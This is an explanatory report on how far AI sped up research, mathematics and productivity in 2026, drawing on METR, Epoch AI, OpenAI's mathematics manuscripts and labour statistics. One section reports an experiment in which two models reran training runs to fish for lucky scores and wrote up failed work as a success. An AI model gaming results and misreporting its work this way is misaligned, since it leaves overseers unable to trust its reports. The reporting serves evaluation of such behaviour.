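Some staff estimated a far bigger effect, Infobae reports. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The pattern was similar in software, where lines of code grew far more than releases.

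Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times about individual bottlenecks. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

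#### Can the models do it alone?

Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was mainly assisting them and made few contributions entirely on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (David Owen and Lynette Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which models worked without human researchers. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. The technique to beat was a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

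On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a laboratory ran a thousand such agents, a person would have to check each of their encouraging reports.

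Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of the human method during training. They did better but still fell short of the original, so having ideas wasn't the only difficulty.

This was a single task, and a demanding one. The comparison was with a human method good enough to publish, and most researchers who set out to invent a training technique presumably don't match it either. A fairer test would include the human failures. But other trials point the same way. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies and contrasts them with agents' progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. Epoch AI also tried six models on its own staff's everyday work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

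These results fit with METR's. Models that can't yet run a research project can double the pace of one if people choose the ideas and judge the results. As long as people have to do that work, the number of good researchers limits how many copies of a model a company can use productively.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, output rose abruptly. Before the autumn of 2026, AI had helped mostly with easier problems. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said that AI had helped solve "fifty-odd" problems and that about six hundred remained. He thought AI had been very good at going through a long list and solving the easiest ones.

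On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most with just one prompt each.

The release contained only about as many papers as mathematicians around the world post online in a week. But it covered about seven times as many open problems as Tao had counted, though "progress" is a looser standard than "solved" and the lists of problems differ. The success rate was about 9%, not much higher than the roughly 8% implied by Tao's figures, so much of the increase seems to have come from trying far more problems.

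A 9% success rate is enough to transform a field when attempts take little effort, but trying more problems can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on November 20. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for 167 years. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof hardly changes the amount of mathematical work done in the world, but it widens the range of problems that people and machines can solve together.

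#### Why mathematics was different

Nearly all of a mathematician's work is thinking. It doesn't require a laboratory, patients or a factory, so a surge in thinking can greatly increase results almost at once.

Checking can also be nearly automatic. The Riemann proof was written in Lean, and the community that maintains the language certified it the day after its release. A reliable checker makes it worthwhile to run a model thousands of times for one right answer. It also lets large teams of agents build on each other's work safely, as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier.

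Software has only part of this advantage. A computer can test whether a program runs correctly, but not whether anybody wants it. A theorem is true even if nobody reads it, so if we measure mathematics by counting theorems, it has no equivalent of the app that nobody downloads. If we counted only the theorems that other mathematicians go on to use, the results might look much more like those from the app stores.

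#### What people still have to do

Only about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean among mathematicians. That leaves nearly 400, all released on a single day, for people to read. If each took a week, one expert would need about eight years of working time to read them all.

A computer-checked proof needs less reading, but an expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, because the computer would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Checking the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof.

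Understanding why a theorem is true takes longer. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. A version with 76,000 lines appeared five days after the announcement, and the same reader could finish it in under three days. Nobody would learn the proof that quickly, but the shorter version makes it possible to try.

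People also supplied the problems. OpenAI used 4,000 that mathematicians had found interesting enough to write down over many years. The model attempted them all at once and presumably solved the easiest. Running it again on the remaining 3,600 or so would probably produce fewer results per attempt, so part of October's surge may have come from clearing a backlog, which can happen only once. Better models will solve more of what is left, and they can also invent new problems, but people still largely judge whether those are worth solving. Alpöge, too, guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until Claude overtook him near the end.

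### National productivity

Theorems barely affect national output because few people pay for them. But if machine cognition were already causing a jump in useful work generally, it should appear in output per hour. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in US businesses outside farming was about 1.9% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Average annual growth since 1947 is about 2.1%, so productivity growth had not jumped by then.

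That quarter ended before most of the developments described here, including the software firm's steepest gains and the speed-up at Anthropic. It is therefore good evidence against an early jump but weak evidence about 2026. Quarterly growth often swings by several percentage points, so even a real change would take a year or more to be distinguishable from that variation.

The software gains alone would be hard to see in total output. Software makes up 2% of national income, so a 30% rise in its useful output, in line with the rise in releases, would add about 0.6% to the total, spread over the years in which developers adopted the tools. The boom that began in 1995 added about 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth every year for nearly a decade. To produce a break of that size, AI would have to bring similar gains to a large part of the economy and keep adding to them each year.
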